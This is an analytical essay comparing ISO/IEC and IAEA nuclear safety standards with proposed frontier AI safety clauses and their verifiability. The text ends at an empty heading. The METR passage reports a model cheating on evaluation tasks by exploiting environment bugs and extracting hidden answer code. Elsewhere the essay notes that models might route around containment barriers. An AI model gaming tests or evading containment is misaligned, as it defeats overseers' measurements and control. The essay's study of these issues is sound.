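# Binding and advisory tiers in frontier AI safety standards, and whether their requirements can be verified

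## What makes a clause binding, advisory or verifiable?

Safety standards in long-established industries sort their contents into three tiers: principles, requirements and guidance. For balconies, the principle is that a building protects the people on them from falling. A requirement under that principle might read, "The guard rail shall be at least 1.1 metres high and shall hold a stated sideways load for one minute." Guidance might add that the bars should run vertically, because children climb horizontal ones. An inspector can check the requirement with a tape measure and a jack, but nobody can inspect the principle by itself. A builder who uses a sheet of glass instead of vertical bars departs from the guidance but still conforms to the standard. The International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safety standards have the same three tiers.

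A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its developer trains it on very large amounts of data instead of writing its behaviour as rules, and the same model may write software, answer questions about biology and operate other computer programs. Governments, standards bodies and developers are now writing safety clauses for such models. For each clause, it matters whether anyone has to follow it and whether anyone else could check that they did.

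### "Shall", "should" and "may"

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) tie each kind of clause in their standards to a verb. Their shared drafting rules, the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2* (ISO/IEC, 2021), use "shall" for a requirement, defined as "objectively verifiable criteria to be fulfilled and from which no deviation is permitted" if someone wants to claim conformity with the document. "Should" marks a recommendation, meaning a course of action that the drafters consider particularly suitable without ruling out others. "Should not" marks one they discourage but do not forbid. "May" gives permission.

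Drafters cannot use "must" in place of "shall", because ISO/IEC reserve "must" for constraints from outside the document, such as a law of nature or the legal conditions of a particular country. They also cannot write "may not" for a prohibition. The rules are meant to let a reader pick out of a long text exactly what has to be satisfied before claiming conformity. A sentence such as "the developer will aim to test for dangerous capabilities" does not fit this scheme, because a reader cannot tell whether a developer who skipped the test has violated it.

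These definitions come from the ninth edition of Part 2, dated 2021, which is still current. A version of Part 1, which covers committee procedure, is due to take effect on 5 October 2026 (ISO, 2026). It cites the 2021 edition of Part 2 in a clause that the Japanese standards bodies JISC/JSA (2026) quote.

If a subject is under technical development and too unsettled for a full International Standard, an ISO/IEC committee can still set requirements, using "shall" rather than "should", in a Technical Specification. ISO/IEC allow competing Technical Specifications on the same subject. A Technical Report, by contrast, can contain only information, such as survey results, and no requirements, recommendations or permissions. An immature field like AI evaluation can therefore have provisional "shall" clauses, provided they pass the other tests below.

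### Two senses of "binding"

By itself, "shall" in a standard binds only those who claim to conform. ISO/IEC state explicitly that a document imposes no obligation on anyone to follow it, and that the obligation comes from elsewhere, such as legislation or a contract that refers to the document. A company can therefore ignore a voluntary standard without breaching anything, but if it claims conformity and skips one "shall", its claim is false.

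A clause can also be binding in the sense of having legal force, whether it uses "shall" or "should". A customer's contract could oblige a supplier to follow every "should" in a standard. If no law or contract mentions a standard, even its strictest "shall" binds only those who choose to follow it. ISO and IEC help keep the two senses separate by forbidding drafters to write contractual or statutory duties into the standard itself.

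Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that a European standard gets its legal effect when the EU cites it in its Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard can claim a presumption of conformity, which means authorities take it to meet the matching part of the law until someone shows otherwise. The provider still has to comply with the law, but its burden of evidence is lighter because it can point to a shared method instead of defending its own approach in detail. Once a standard is cited, the choice between "shall" and "should" affects what a provider has to do to earn the presumption, so drafting committees have reason to argue over that choice.

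### Which requirements a standard may contain

Clause 5.5 of the ISO/IEC rulebook, which has the same number and wording in the 2018 and current editions, allows drafters to include only requirements that can be objectively verified. It bars phrases such as "sufficiently strong" and "of adequate strength" because they are subjective. It also bars any requirement on a product's stability, reliability or lifetime unless a known test can check the claim in a reasonably short time. A manufacturer's guarantee cannot replace such a test, because it is a commercial matter rather than a technical one.

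The ISO/IEC Directives do not define "reasonably short" numerically, so a committee has to judge how long a test may take. The phrase would probably not meet the Directives' own rule against subjective wording, but the drafting rules for standards are not applied to the Directives themselves.

Much of the vocabulary of AI safety, such as "adequate safeguards", "acceptable risk" and "robust against misuse", does not meet clause 5.5 on its own. The usual fix is to add a quantity and a method, as the balcony rule does by specifying a height and a load. Bisconti and Galisai describe the same fix for legislation. In their account, a statutory duty to manage risk remains a general principle until someone breaks it down into tasks, documents and checks that people can carry out and audit. A duty of robustness needs test suites, a description of the faults to test for, and written criteria for passing.

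The ban on untestable reliability claims is harder to get around. The requirement "The model shall cause a serious accident less than once in ten million uses" contains a number and no subjective word, but it still fails clause 5.5 if no test can confirm so low a rate in a reasonable time. The statistics of rare failures make such confirmation very difficult.

In clause 5.4, on performance, ISO/IEC want requirements to state, whenever possible, how a product performs rather than how its maker designs it. In their example, "The table shall have four wooden legs" is a design requirement. The performance version requires the table to withstand stated tests of stability and strength, which leaves a manufacturer free to use three legs, or steel. For the same reason, drafters usually leave out the manufacturing process and rely on tests of the finished product.

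ISO/IEC warn that a list of performance requirements can miss a feature that matters, and that testing for performance can become complicated, costly and slow. They also make an exception for fields where drafters cannot avoid referring to the manufacturing process, such as hot rolling and extrusion. For pressure vessels, they accept that someone may have to inspect the process itself. They do not give the reason, but it is presumably that a vessel with a flawed weld may hold on the day of the test and burst a year later.

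An AI model looks more like the pressure vessel than the table, because it can pass every test and later fail on an input that no tester tried. This is an argument for clauses about how the developer trains and examines the model. But an inspector of AI training would have less idea what to look for than an inspector of pressure vessels. Pressure vessel inspectors know from long experience which flaws in a weld lead to a burst, while nobody has a comparable list of the flaws in a training process that lead to dangerous behaviour.

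For most complex products, ISO/IEC concede that nobody can write exhaustive performance requirements, and they prefer that the supplier provide a list of performance data, measured as the standard specifies. AI developers publish something similar in system cards, which describe a model's intended use, limits and known risks. But ISO/IEC do not accept this approach for health and safety requirements, because publishing a failure rate shows buyers what to expect but does not limit the rate.

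### Four kinds of requirement

How an outsider could check an AI requirement depends largely on what the requirement governs. Suppose a model with access to software tools might break into computers unrelated to its task. A drafter could write at least four different clauses to address this hazard.

| Kind of requirement | What it governs | Illustrative clause | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|---|
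| Outcome | How the model or system behaves | The model shall not attack any computer that its operator has not authorised it to touch. | Knowledge of how the model behaves in every use |
| Test | The result on a stated test | In 1,000 runs of a named test with decoy computers, the model shall attack a decoy in no more than one run. | The test, the model and the same supporting software |
| Process | What the developer does, documents or reports | Before release, staff who had no part in building the model shall try to provoke such attacks and shall record every attempt. | The records, and interviews with the staff |
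| Containment | The ordinary engineered system around the model | The computer that runs the model shall have no network route except to addresses on a written list, and shall log every connection. | The network settings, a scan and the logs |

An outsider can easily show that a model has broken an outcome requirement, since one attack on a hospital's server is enough. The outsider can hardly ever confirm that the model meets the requirement, because a month without incidents is little evidence of compliance.

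A test requirement makes the question finite but also narrows it. The clause in the table is about decoys, while the people who want it care about real computers. The clause also needs more detail than the table gives. Bisconti and Galisai point out that the same model with the same input and nominally the same settings can produce different outputs from one run to the next, so two laboratories will not get identical results even if both run the test correctly. They propose redefining reproducibility as the stability of measured properties under controlled variation. A laboratory would fix the random seeds and software versions for a baseline measurement, then vary the conditions in ways that resemble real use and report the spread along with the score. The developer would supply a packaged test environment so that third parties could rerun the test.

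Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general AI standard cannot set pass marks that make sense in every sector, since a miss rate that people tolerate in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose that the general standard define the tests and that separate documents set the pass marks for each sector. This works less well for a frontier model, because people use it in all sectors at once and its gravest hazards are not specific to any sector. The "one run in 1,000" in the table is an arbitrary round number, and a real committee would struggle to choose a much better one.

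Auditors are used to checking process requirements. Bisconti and Galisai propose several for AI: a written hazard analysis, documentation linking each hazard to its control and to the check of that control, and attacks on the system by a team organisationally independent of its developers, whose findings inform corrections. An outsider can establish that the team existed, when it worked and what it wrote down, but would find it more difficult to establish how hard it tried.

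Assessors can check containment requirements mostly with methods that security auditors already have, because these requirements concern conventional hardware and software. Bisconti and Galisai would require logs with synchronised clocks and tamper detection and, for models that act through tools, a record of every tool call with its parameters and output. An auditor may still miss an unexpected network route, but looking for one is ordinary security work. The line between containment and process requirements is not always sharp. A rule that logs must exist is a containment requirement, but a rule that somebody must read them each morning is a process requirement.

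### Meeting a clause and being safer

Checking whether a developer meets a clause requires different evidence from finding out whether meeting it makes anyone safer. For example, an inspector can use a tape measure to check that a balcony rail is 1.1 metres high, taking the required height as given. Judging whether 1.1 metres is high enough to prevent falls requires accident figures and data on the heights of the people who lean on rails.

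Standards bodies have developed detailed guidance on assessing conformity. A February 2026 drafting guide (ISO/IEC, 2026) covers documents that contain requirements for the thing being assessed, methods such as tests, and rules for the organisations that do the assessing. This guidance helps an assessor judge soundly whether a requirement has been met, but it cannot make up for a badly chosen requirement.

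For AI, showing that a developer conforms to a clause can fall far short of showing that the clause reduces harm. Under the process clause in the table, a developer could give three people one afternoon to provoke attacks, record every attempt and conform in full. To learn whether the clause reduces harm, someone would have to check whether such teams find the faults that later cause incidents, or compare developers that use them with developers that do not. Bisconti and Galisai write that none of the requirements they propose would "solve AI safety in the abstract". They claim that the requirements would let people compare systems, notice when a new version gets worse, and hold providers to what they have said. This limited claim seems reasonable, but it rests on an argument from engineering practice. They report no trial in which separate laboratories applied such clauses to one model and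 reached the same finding.

A committee that follows Clause 5.5 and admits only verifiable clauses will tend to fill its standard with what is easy to verify, such as documents, dates and network settings. A developer could meet every requirement in such a standard and still have a dangerous model.

The AI clauses people most want are outcome requirements: the model shall not help anyone build a biological weapon, shall not deceive the people who oversee it, and shall not act outside their control. These requirements address the harm most directly, and few people doubt that a model that met them would be safer. They are also the hardest of the four kinds to verify, and under the ISO/IEC rule, a drafter who cannot name a way to verify one must leave it out of the requirements.

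## How does nuclear safety divide principles, requirements and guidance?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, has run a safety standards programme for over 50 years and published more than 200 standards. It calls the three tiers Safety Fundamentals (the principles), Safety Requirements and Safety Guides.

The top tier is a single short document, the IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006). It sets one objective, to protect people and the environment from the harmful effects of ionising radiation, and ten principles for achieving it. One principle puts the prime responsibility for safety on whoever runs the facility, and another calls for an independent regulator. The document contains very little engineering because it is written for non-specialist senior officials who make decisions about nuclear energy.

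The IAEA made these ten principles by merging three older sets, on nuclear installations, radioactive waste and radiation protection. While merging them, it decided that some of the old principles worked better as requirements and moved them down a tier. A clause's tier is therefore a drafting decision that the IAEA can revise.

The IAEA's *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, revised in 2016, is the second-tier volume on reactor design. Each numbered requirement is a "shall" clause, followed by paragraphs with further "shall" clauses. Safety Guides, such as the IAEA's *Design of Instrumentation and Control Systems for Nuclear Power Plants*, recommend ways to meet the requirements.

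The IAEA uses "shall" and "should" much as ISO/IEC do, but its "should" is stronger. An IAEA guide expresses a consensus that the recommended measures, or equivalent ones, are necessary, so a designer who departs from a guide is expected to have an equally good alternative.

### Whom the standards bind

The ten principles bind the IAEA in its own operations and states in operations that the agency assists. Otherwise, states may choose whether to adopt them. According to *International safety standards*, a set of IAEA training slides, the requirements and guides have the same status, but the Board of Governors, on which member states sit, approves requirements, while the Director General approves guides. This lets the agency revise its guidance without taking each change to the Board.

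In Britain, for example, ONR's *The IAEA's International Safety Standards* explains that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) used the IAEA standards as a benchmark when it reviewed its own guidance. Operators' legal obligations come from British law. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may operate a reactor without an ONR licence. Condition 23 of the standard licence requires the holder to produce an adequate safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the operation is safe, but does not mention pumps, valves or failure rates.

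Inspectors use ONR's Safety Assessment Principles to help judge whether a safety case is adequate. In ONR's consultation edition, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), eight fundamental principles based on the IAEA's use "must" because they closely reflect legal and international obligations. The rest typically use "should". An operator can propose a different approach, but the inspector has to be assured that it provides equivalent safety. Technical Assessment Guides advise inspectors on particular subjects. One of these guides, ONR's *Design Basis Analysis* (2022), states that it is not intended as prescriptive instructions to licensees.

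Many IAEA requirements that say "shall" therefore appear in Britain as guidance telling inspectors what "should" be done. Operators have one broad binding duty, to have an adequate safety case, and the detail is advisory. This arrangement works because ONR decides what "adequate" means and operators need its licence to operate. It would be weak if operators could decide that for themselves.

### The single failure criterion, from principle to pump

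The single failure criterion is a good example to trace from principles through requirements to guidance. It requires a safety system to still be able to do its job when any one thing in it has failed, along with anything else that failure causes to fail. *Assessing Regulatory Requirements and Guidelines for the Single Failure Criterion* (Basic and Vrbanic, 2015), a report for Canada's nuclear regulator, compares how different countries apply the criterion.

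| Level | What the text asks for | What an inspector examines |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA Principle 8 | All practical efforts to prevent and mitigate accidents, mainly through several independent layers of protection | Whether the design as a whole has such layers |
| IAEA Requirement 25 | The single failure criterion, applied to each safety group | The list of safety groups, and an analysis that fails their components one at a time |
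| IAEA Safety Guides | Cautious assumptions in accident analysis, and limits on how long equipment may be out of service | The assumptions, the operating limits and the maintenance records |
| ONR guide on design basis analysis | Proof that the safety equipment copes with each fault despite the most limiting single failure | The list of faults, and the link from each fault to the equipment that protects against it |

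Principle 8 is too general to check by itself. The IAEA explains it using "defence in depth", meaning several consecutive, independent levels of protection that would all have to fail before anyone was harmed. When properly implemented, defence in depth ensures that no single technical, human or organisational failure could lead to harm.

Requirement 25 obliges the designer to put part of this idea into practice. The criterion "shall be applied to each safety group incorporated in the plant design". A safety group is all the equipment that must act after a particular fault, such as a burst pipe. Basic and Vrbanic point out that the volume on reactor design uses the term only in this requirement and does not define it, so readers have to consult the IAEA's separate glossary.

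Suppose a reactor needs emergency cooling water after a pipe bursts, and the designer provides two pumps, either of which is enough. The analyst first assumes that pump A does not start. Pump B still supplies the water, and pump A would do the same if pump B did not start. The analyst then assumes that a valve in the pipe shared by both pumps sticks shut. No water reaches the reactor, so the design fails the criterion, and the designer has to add a second pipe with its own valve.

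The analyst would then do the same for the power supply and the control signals. Under the IAEA requirements, an unintended action, such as a valve closing without a command, also counts as a failure. The failure of a passive component, such as a pipe, counts too, unless the designer can justify with high confidence that such a failure is very unlikely and that the original fault would not affect the component.

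If pump A is out of service for maintenance, one failure in pump B leaves the reactor without emergency cooling. Under the British principles that Basic and Vrbanic reviewed, the analyst should therefore assume the worst combination of equipment outages that the plant's rules normally permit. The designer may then need to add a third pump, or the operator may have to shut down the reactor during repairs. Under an IAEA guide, operators may have equipment out of service for limited periods, but should consider how long they can continue without an unacceptable increase in risk.

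Even this criterion leaves room for interpretation. The Japanese rules in Basic and Vrbanic's comparison require designers to consider only active failures, such as a pump that does not start, in the short term. In the long term, designers must consider either an active or a passive failure, unless someone could repair the component in time. In its account of the UK EPR reactor design, EDF Energy claims compliance with the criterion but adds that British expectations call for a further review of passive failures for every fault in the design basis. If the review finds a weak point, the next step is to assess whether to change the design, rather than to rule it out automatically.

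A plant can also meet the criterion and still be vulnerable, because one event can disable several components at once. Two pumps in the same room give little protection against a flood in that room. In 2011, the tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan disabled nearly all of the plant's emergency diesel generators. The IAEA has a separate requirement for such common cause failures, and designers have to consider physical separation and different types of equipment. Using one AI model to watch another has a similar problem if both were trained on the same data, because they may miss the same things.

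### What makes the criterion checkable

An inspector can check the single failure criterion mostly on paper, without disabling anything in a reactor. The plant has a finite list of components, each with a stated function, and engineers can use the laws of heat and fluid flow to work out what happens to the core when one component fails. If two competent analysts disagree, they can usually trace the disagreement to a particular assumption.

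The analysis depends on how well engineers know the components, and several IAEA requirements make them acquire that knowledge. Designers must set limits on the key physical parameters of each item important to safety. They must run a qualification programme to verify that the item will work in the expected heat, vibration and radiation, and after years of ageing. They must follow recognised national or international engineering codes, and should preferably use designs already proven in equivalent applications. People who did not do the original design work must verify the design before the plant operates.

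The IAEA also tells designers to prefer equipment that fails in a predictable and visible way. A pump that stops with an alarm is easier to plan for than one that keeps running but delivers only half the water. If designers cannot make an item as testable as they would like, they have to justify this, specify indirect ways of checking it, and add safety margins or other precautions.

These foundations also let regulators use accident frequencies too low to confirm by observing a plant. In the British principles that Basic and Vrbanic reviewed, the "broadly acceptable" frequency for accidents that kill 100 people or more was one in ten million per year. Engineers estimate the frequency of such accidents by combining failure rates for pumps, valves and power supplies in a model of the plant. The estimate can be badly wrong if the model leaves out a way for several components to fail together,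 but an outsider can still examine the inputs and redo the calculation.

### Nuclear clauses that are hard to check

Many IAEA requirements are harder to check because they contain phrases such as "as appropriate" and "as far as is practicable", which are hard to reconcile with the ISO/IEC rule that a requirement must be objectively verifiable. For instance, the levels of defence in depth only have to be independent "as far as is practicable", and an outsider cannot determine by measurement whether a facility meets that standard. The nuclear regime relies on a regulator's judgement instead. Under the IAEA principles, a facility may start up only after the operator has satisfied the regulator that its safety measures are adequate.

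Clauses about people are harder still. The IAEA's third principle calls for effective leadership for safety, and its explanation calls for a safety culture that includes personal commitment at all levels and a questioning attitude. The second tier also contains such clauses. Under the IAEA requirements on reactor design, every organisation whose work is important to the safety of the design "shall be responsible for ensuring that safety matters are given the highest priority". Another volume of requirements, *Leadership and Management for Safety*, is devoted to the subject and applies to regulators as well as operators.

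An inspector can check for signs of a safety culture, such as whether a company has a safety committee, trains its staff and investigates near misses. The inspector can also interview engineers and ask what happened the last time one of them raised a concern. But a company can produce many of these signs without having the culture. Its staff may have learned to give good answers in interviews, and it is hard to know whether an engineer would delay a profitable restart because of a doubt.

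According to the IAEA's slides, all safety requirements have the same status. The clause about priorities therefore formally ranks with the single failure criterion, although an inspector can establish far less about it. The IAEA keeps clauses that are hard to check because bad management can undermine good equipment, and it includes them alongside many others that inspectors can check. This precedent does not support the idea that every "shall" needs a test, but it also does not show that a "shall" without a test works well.

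### When knowledge is thin

Nuclear regulators use a graded approach, in which the effort that goes into safety depends on the risk. They examine a power reactor more thoroughly than a hospital X-ray machine, for example. This approach is itself a requirement. Under Requirement 1 of the IAEA's *Safety Assessment for Facilities and Activities*, the scope and detail of a safety assessment must be consistent with the magnitude of the possible radiation risks. Assessors also consider how mature or complex the facility is.

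Grading sometimes means doing less safety work. A new type of reactor may contain little radioactive material, which is a reason to do less, but it may also be poorly understood, which is a reason to do more. The IAEA has addressed this in a draft guide, DS537, *Safety Demonstration of Innovative Technology in Nuclear Power Plants*, which it sent to member states for comment. The draft covers designs with new fuels, coolants or materials, for which engineers may lack operating experience, validated computer models and applicable codes.

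The IAEA says that a smaller possible release can justify a lighter assessment, while large uncertainties may call for more work than a conventional plant would need. It adds that the guide should not be read as weakening existing requirements. Uncertainty about a new reactor therefore raises the burden of proof, and a developer who argues that nobody knows enough to assess the reactor gives the regulator a reason to withhold permission.

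The draft recommends that the developer first write down what it does not know, including new ways the equipment might fail. The developer should then run a research programme, which could include repeatable tests, prototypes and computer models. It should vary its assumptions to see which matter, and look in particular for "cliff edges", where a small change in conditions leads to a much worse outcome. If uncertainty remains, the options include tighter operating limits, longer testing before normal operation, and backup equipment that works differently.

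Two of the IAEA's recommendations address problems that AI developers would recognise. The first is that the safety assessment should refer to one frozen configuration of the system, and the effect of any later change should be evaluated. The second is for technologies that nobody has used before, where independent reviewers may lack expertise. The IAEA suggests drawing on experts from several organisations with related experience, while guarding against bias in their judgements.

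Some requirements don't make sense for new designs. Reactor designers normally have to plan for the core melting, but in some new designs the fuel is already liquid. In such cases, the draft recommends alternative approaches that are based on the technology's characteristics and endorsed by the national regulator. The designer of a liquid-fuel reactor might instead have to consider what happens if the fuel freezes. It is easier to change a requirement's content while keeping its purpose when a separate principle states that purpose.

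However, the draft is for people who have a new coolant or fuel but still understand most of the physics and can use most of the existing engineering. Under the IAEA's parent requirement on unproven designs, designers have to demonstrate safety through research, performance tests with specific acceptance criteria, or experience from other relevant applications. They also have to monitor the new feature in service to verify that the plant behaves as expected. This presupposes that someone has predicted how the plant will behave, and nobody can predict a frontier AI model's behavior in much detail.

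### An "IAEA for AI"

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that the world would likely need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most powerful AI projects, with the power to inspect systems, require audits and test compliance with safety standards. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House rejected the comparison the same year in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. In *Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety* (2024), Seokki Cha looked for lessons specifically in the agency's work on nuclear safety.

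Part of the disagreement arises because the IAEA does two different jobs. Its best-known inspectors work on safeguards, checking under agreements with states that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The agency also sets safety standards and offers reviews to states that want help applying them, but regulating safety is a national responsibility. An international body that inspected AI developers for compliance with safety standards would have a power over safety that the IAEA lacks.

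One common objection is that AI has no equivalent of uranium. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to copy nuclear safeguards, because inspectors can weigh nuclear material and check the result against records, while a trained model is a file that someone can copy. Inspectors could count the specialised chips that developers need for training, but that would not show how a model behaves. The objection matters much less for a body that only writes standards, since the IAEA's reactor design requirements leave the accounting for nuclear material to other documents.

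A second objection is that standards like these take too long to write. The IAEA began meeting to draft its ten principles in 2000, and its Board approved them in September 2006. An AI standard that took six years would describe models that nobody used any more. But principles such as "the developer is responsible for safety" should not go out of date that quickly, and the parts that do, such as the choice of tests, belong in guidance. Like the IAEA, an AI body could use separate approval routes, with governments approving the principles and requirements and its technical staff revising the guidance every few months.

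The hardest objection to answer is that a committee writing frontier AI standards could copy the form of the IAEA's documents and still be guessing at what to require. The IAEA could draw on decades of reactor operation, including accidents, when it decided what to make mandatory. There is far less experience with frontier AI to draw on today.

The layering transfers quite well to AI because it doesn't depend on the physics of reactors, and separating a stable purpose from changeable methods is probably more useful in a field that moves fast. But the British example suggests that the layers are not enough by themselves. ONR can leave most of its detail in "should" clauses because operators need its permission and have to persuade it that any alternative is as safe. If AI developers could depart from guidance without persuading anyone, the same documents would have much less effect.

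The verifiability of nuclear safety requirements mostly does not carry over to frontier AI, at least for clauses about how a model behaves, and labelling those clauses as requirements would not change this. Analysts have no list of a model's components with a stated job for each, no table of the components' failure rates, and no accepted theory for calculating what happens when one fails.

The single failure criterion transfers better to containment requirements. An assessor could list the barriers that keep a model from reaching the internet, then switch them off one at a time in a test environment. If disabling one firewall rule opened a route, the system would fail the criterion, much as two pumps behind one valve would. The analogy is limited even here because, unlike a stuck valve, a capable model might search for a way around the next barrier, so the assessor could not treat the failures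 as independent.

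## Why is an AI model's behaviour harder to characterise than an engineered system's?

A resistance thermometer in a reactor's cooling circuit contains a thin platinum wire whose electrical resistance rises with temperature. Its data sheet gives the resistance at each temperature, the range over which the figures hold and the largest error to expect. Engineers know how such thermometers fail: the wire breaks, moisture gets into the housing, or the readings drift over several years. If a laboratory has checked one at 0, 100 and 200 °C, an engineer can rely on it at 140 °C, because the resistance of platinum follows a smooth curve that physicists have measured many times.

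An engineer would call this thermometer well characterised. It has a specification, an operating range, known ways of failing, and a model that predicts its behaviour between tested points. The predictive model matters most, because with it engineers need only three measurements to cover every temperature in between. The paper analysis behind the single failure criterion depends on parts being this well characterised.

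Frontier AI models lack most of this. Developers can run thousands of tests on a model, but they have no equivalent of the platinum curve to infer from the results how the model will behave on an untested input.

### What a trained model lacks

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) commissioned Adelard, a London safety consultancy, to examine how nuclear sites could use AI safely. In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), Adelard points out that ordinary software assurance assumes somebody has specified the correct behaviour for every input. For AI, this is usually false. A developer may want a program that finds people in photographs, but nobody can write a complete rule for which arrangements of pixels show a person. If somebody could, they could probably program the rule directly and would not need AI.

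The developer collects examples instead of writing a specification. In practice the examples become the specification, and they may not capture what the developer had in mind. In one of Adelard's illustrations, a program that should learn to find anomalies in X-rays learns to recognise a hospital's name printed on the images, because most of the positive examples came from that hospital. A frontier model's specification is even looser, since its developer wants it to help with almost anything a user might ask.

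The thermometer has one input, while a frontier model accepts any text, including whatever web pages and files its tools return. Testers of conventional software also face more inputs than they can try, so they test boundaries. If a shop's program adds a delivery charge to orders under £50, they try £49.99 and £50.00. Because they can read the code, they assume that £20 and £30 give similar results. According to Adelard, this method fails for AI because testers often cannot tell where the boundaries are and cannot assume that behaviour between them is predictable, since AI systems have failed on inputs far from any obvious edge case.

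Someone also has to decide whether each answer is right. Adelard expects that people will have to review most test cases, because AI typically does work that used to need a person, and this limits how many tests anyone can run. Developers and researchers often have another AI model mark the answers instead, which allows far more tests but requires them to trust a marker that is itself poorly characterised.

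Safety engineers normally learn a lot about a system by analysing its components one at a time, as with the two cooling pumps. A neural network also has components, its billions of numerical weights, but Adelard writes that attributing a failure to a particular part of the model or to particular weights is often very difficult or meaningless.

Another standard technique is the hazard and operability study, in which a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process to find deviations from the design intent. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that frontier AI can strain such methods, which engineers developed for bounded and deterministic systems. A team can ask what happens if there is less coolant than the designer intended, but it is much harder to say what "less" would mean for a model that writes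 legal advice, or whose intention the team should compare it with.

When a thermometer fails, a technician can replace it without changing the rest of the plant. To correct a fault in a trained model, a developer changes the training data or method, which can affect the model's behaviour on every input, including those it previously handled well. According to Adelard, even the order of the training data can significantly affect the result, so almost any change to the training requires complete revalidation. A developer that releases a new version every few months has to repeat its measurements just as often. Results from the old version are still evidence about the new one, but nobody can say with much precision how similar the two are.

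The safeguards around a model have a milder form of the same problem. In older industries, practitioners know the limits of their controls from years of use. Ziosi and colleagues found that evidence on how well frontier AI controls work is severely limited, and that some controls have no sustained record in real conditions.

Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software. It calls the difficulties of specifying and testing one "effectively insurmountable" with current technology for all but the simplest applications. It advises nuclear sites to design the surrounding system so that the AI's failures are tolerable, rather than to avoid AI, for example by restricting the AI's outputs to a range that is safe whatever it recommends. This approach suits a program that adjusts a temperature setting, since engineers can work out which settings are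 safe. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model that writes software and sends emails, because nobody can list every email that would be safe to send.

### Different scores for the same model

Even a model's measured skill at puzzles can depend on the harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions during a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar computer games whose rules the player has to work out. In September 2026, the organisation that runs it published two headline scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%, both for the same semi-private set of games.

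ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a lower score with a Standard harness than with a Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only whatever notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for the model, keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the game's history when it grows too long. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

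| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the score depends heavily on the reasoning setting, but more reasoning does not always raise it. Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. With the Provider Adapter harness, the setting hardly matters, partly because a score near 100% has little room to rise.

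OpenAI had found the likely reason two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

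OpenAI has a commercial interest in the higher numbers, but its explanation is plausible. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses and regards them as measuring different things. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the software its developer built for it. Readers can easily confuse the two. The technology news site TNW admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with a 7.8% for Sol that came from the Standard harness.

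If a standard required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80% on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would need them under one harness but not the other. The committee could name a harness in the clause, which would at least make the result repeatable. But a generic harness may understate what a model can do for customers who use a better one, and a developer allowed to choose its own harness could pick a poor one to stay below the threshold.

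The risk of understatement is greatest in tests for dangerous capabilities, where a low score allows a developer to release a model. Success at a task shows that the model can do it, but failure may only show that the tester elicited the capability poorly. Ziosi and colleagues note that evaluators may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will have, and that small differences in prompts and implementation can change results considerably.

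Scoring rules can matter as much as the harness. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

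METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, which gives Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating raises the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). Counting cheating as success raises the estimate to more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

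It's not obvious which rule is right. Stealing the answer doesn't show whether a model can do the task, and it may itself take considerable skill. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a developer might change the result by rewriting a few sentences.

In other cases the test itself is wrong. Developers long used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems checked by human reviewers, to compare models' coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the automated tests required particular implementation details and so rejected many working solutions.

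Because OpenAI chose problems that o3 found difficult, the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Still, 82 flawed problems are about a sixth of the set. Such flaws matter more as models improve, because flawed problems make up a growing share of those that a good model still fails. A committee that required a score of 95% on SWE-bench Verified could have rejected models for giving correct answers.

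### How consistently do agents behave?

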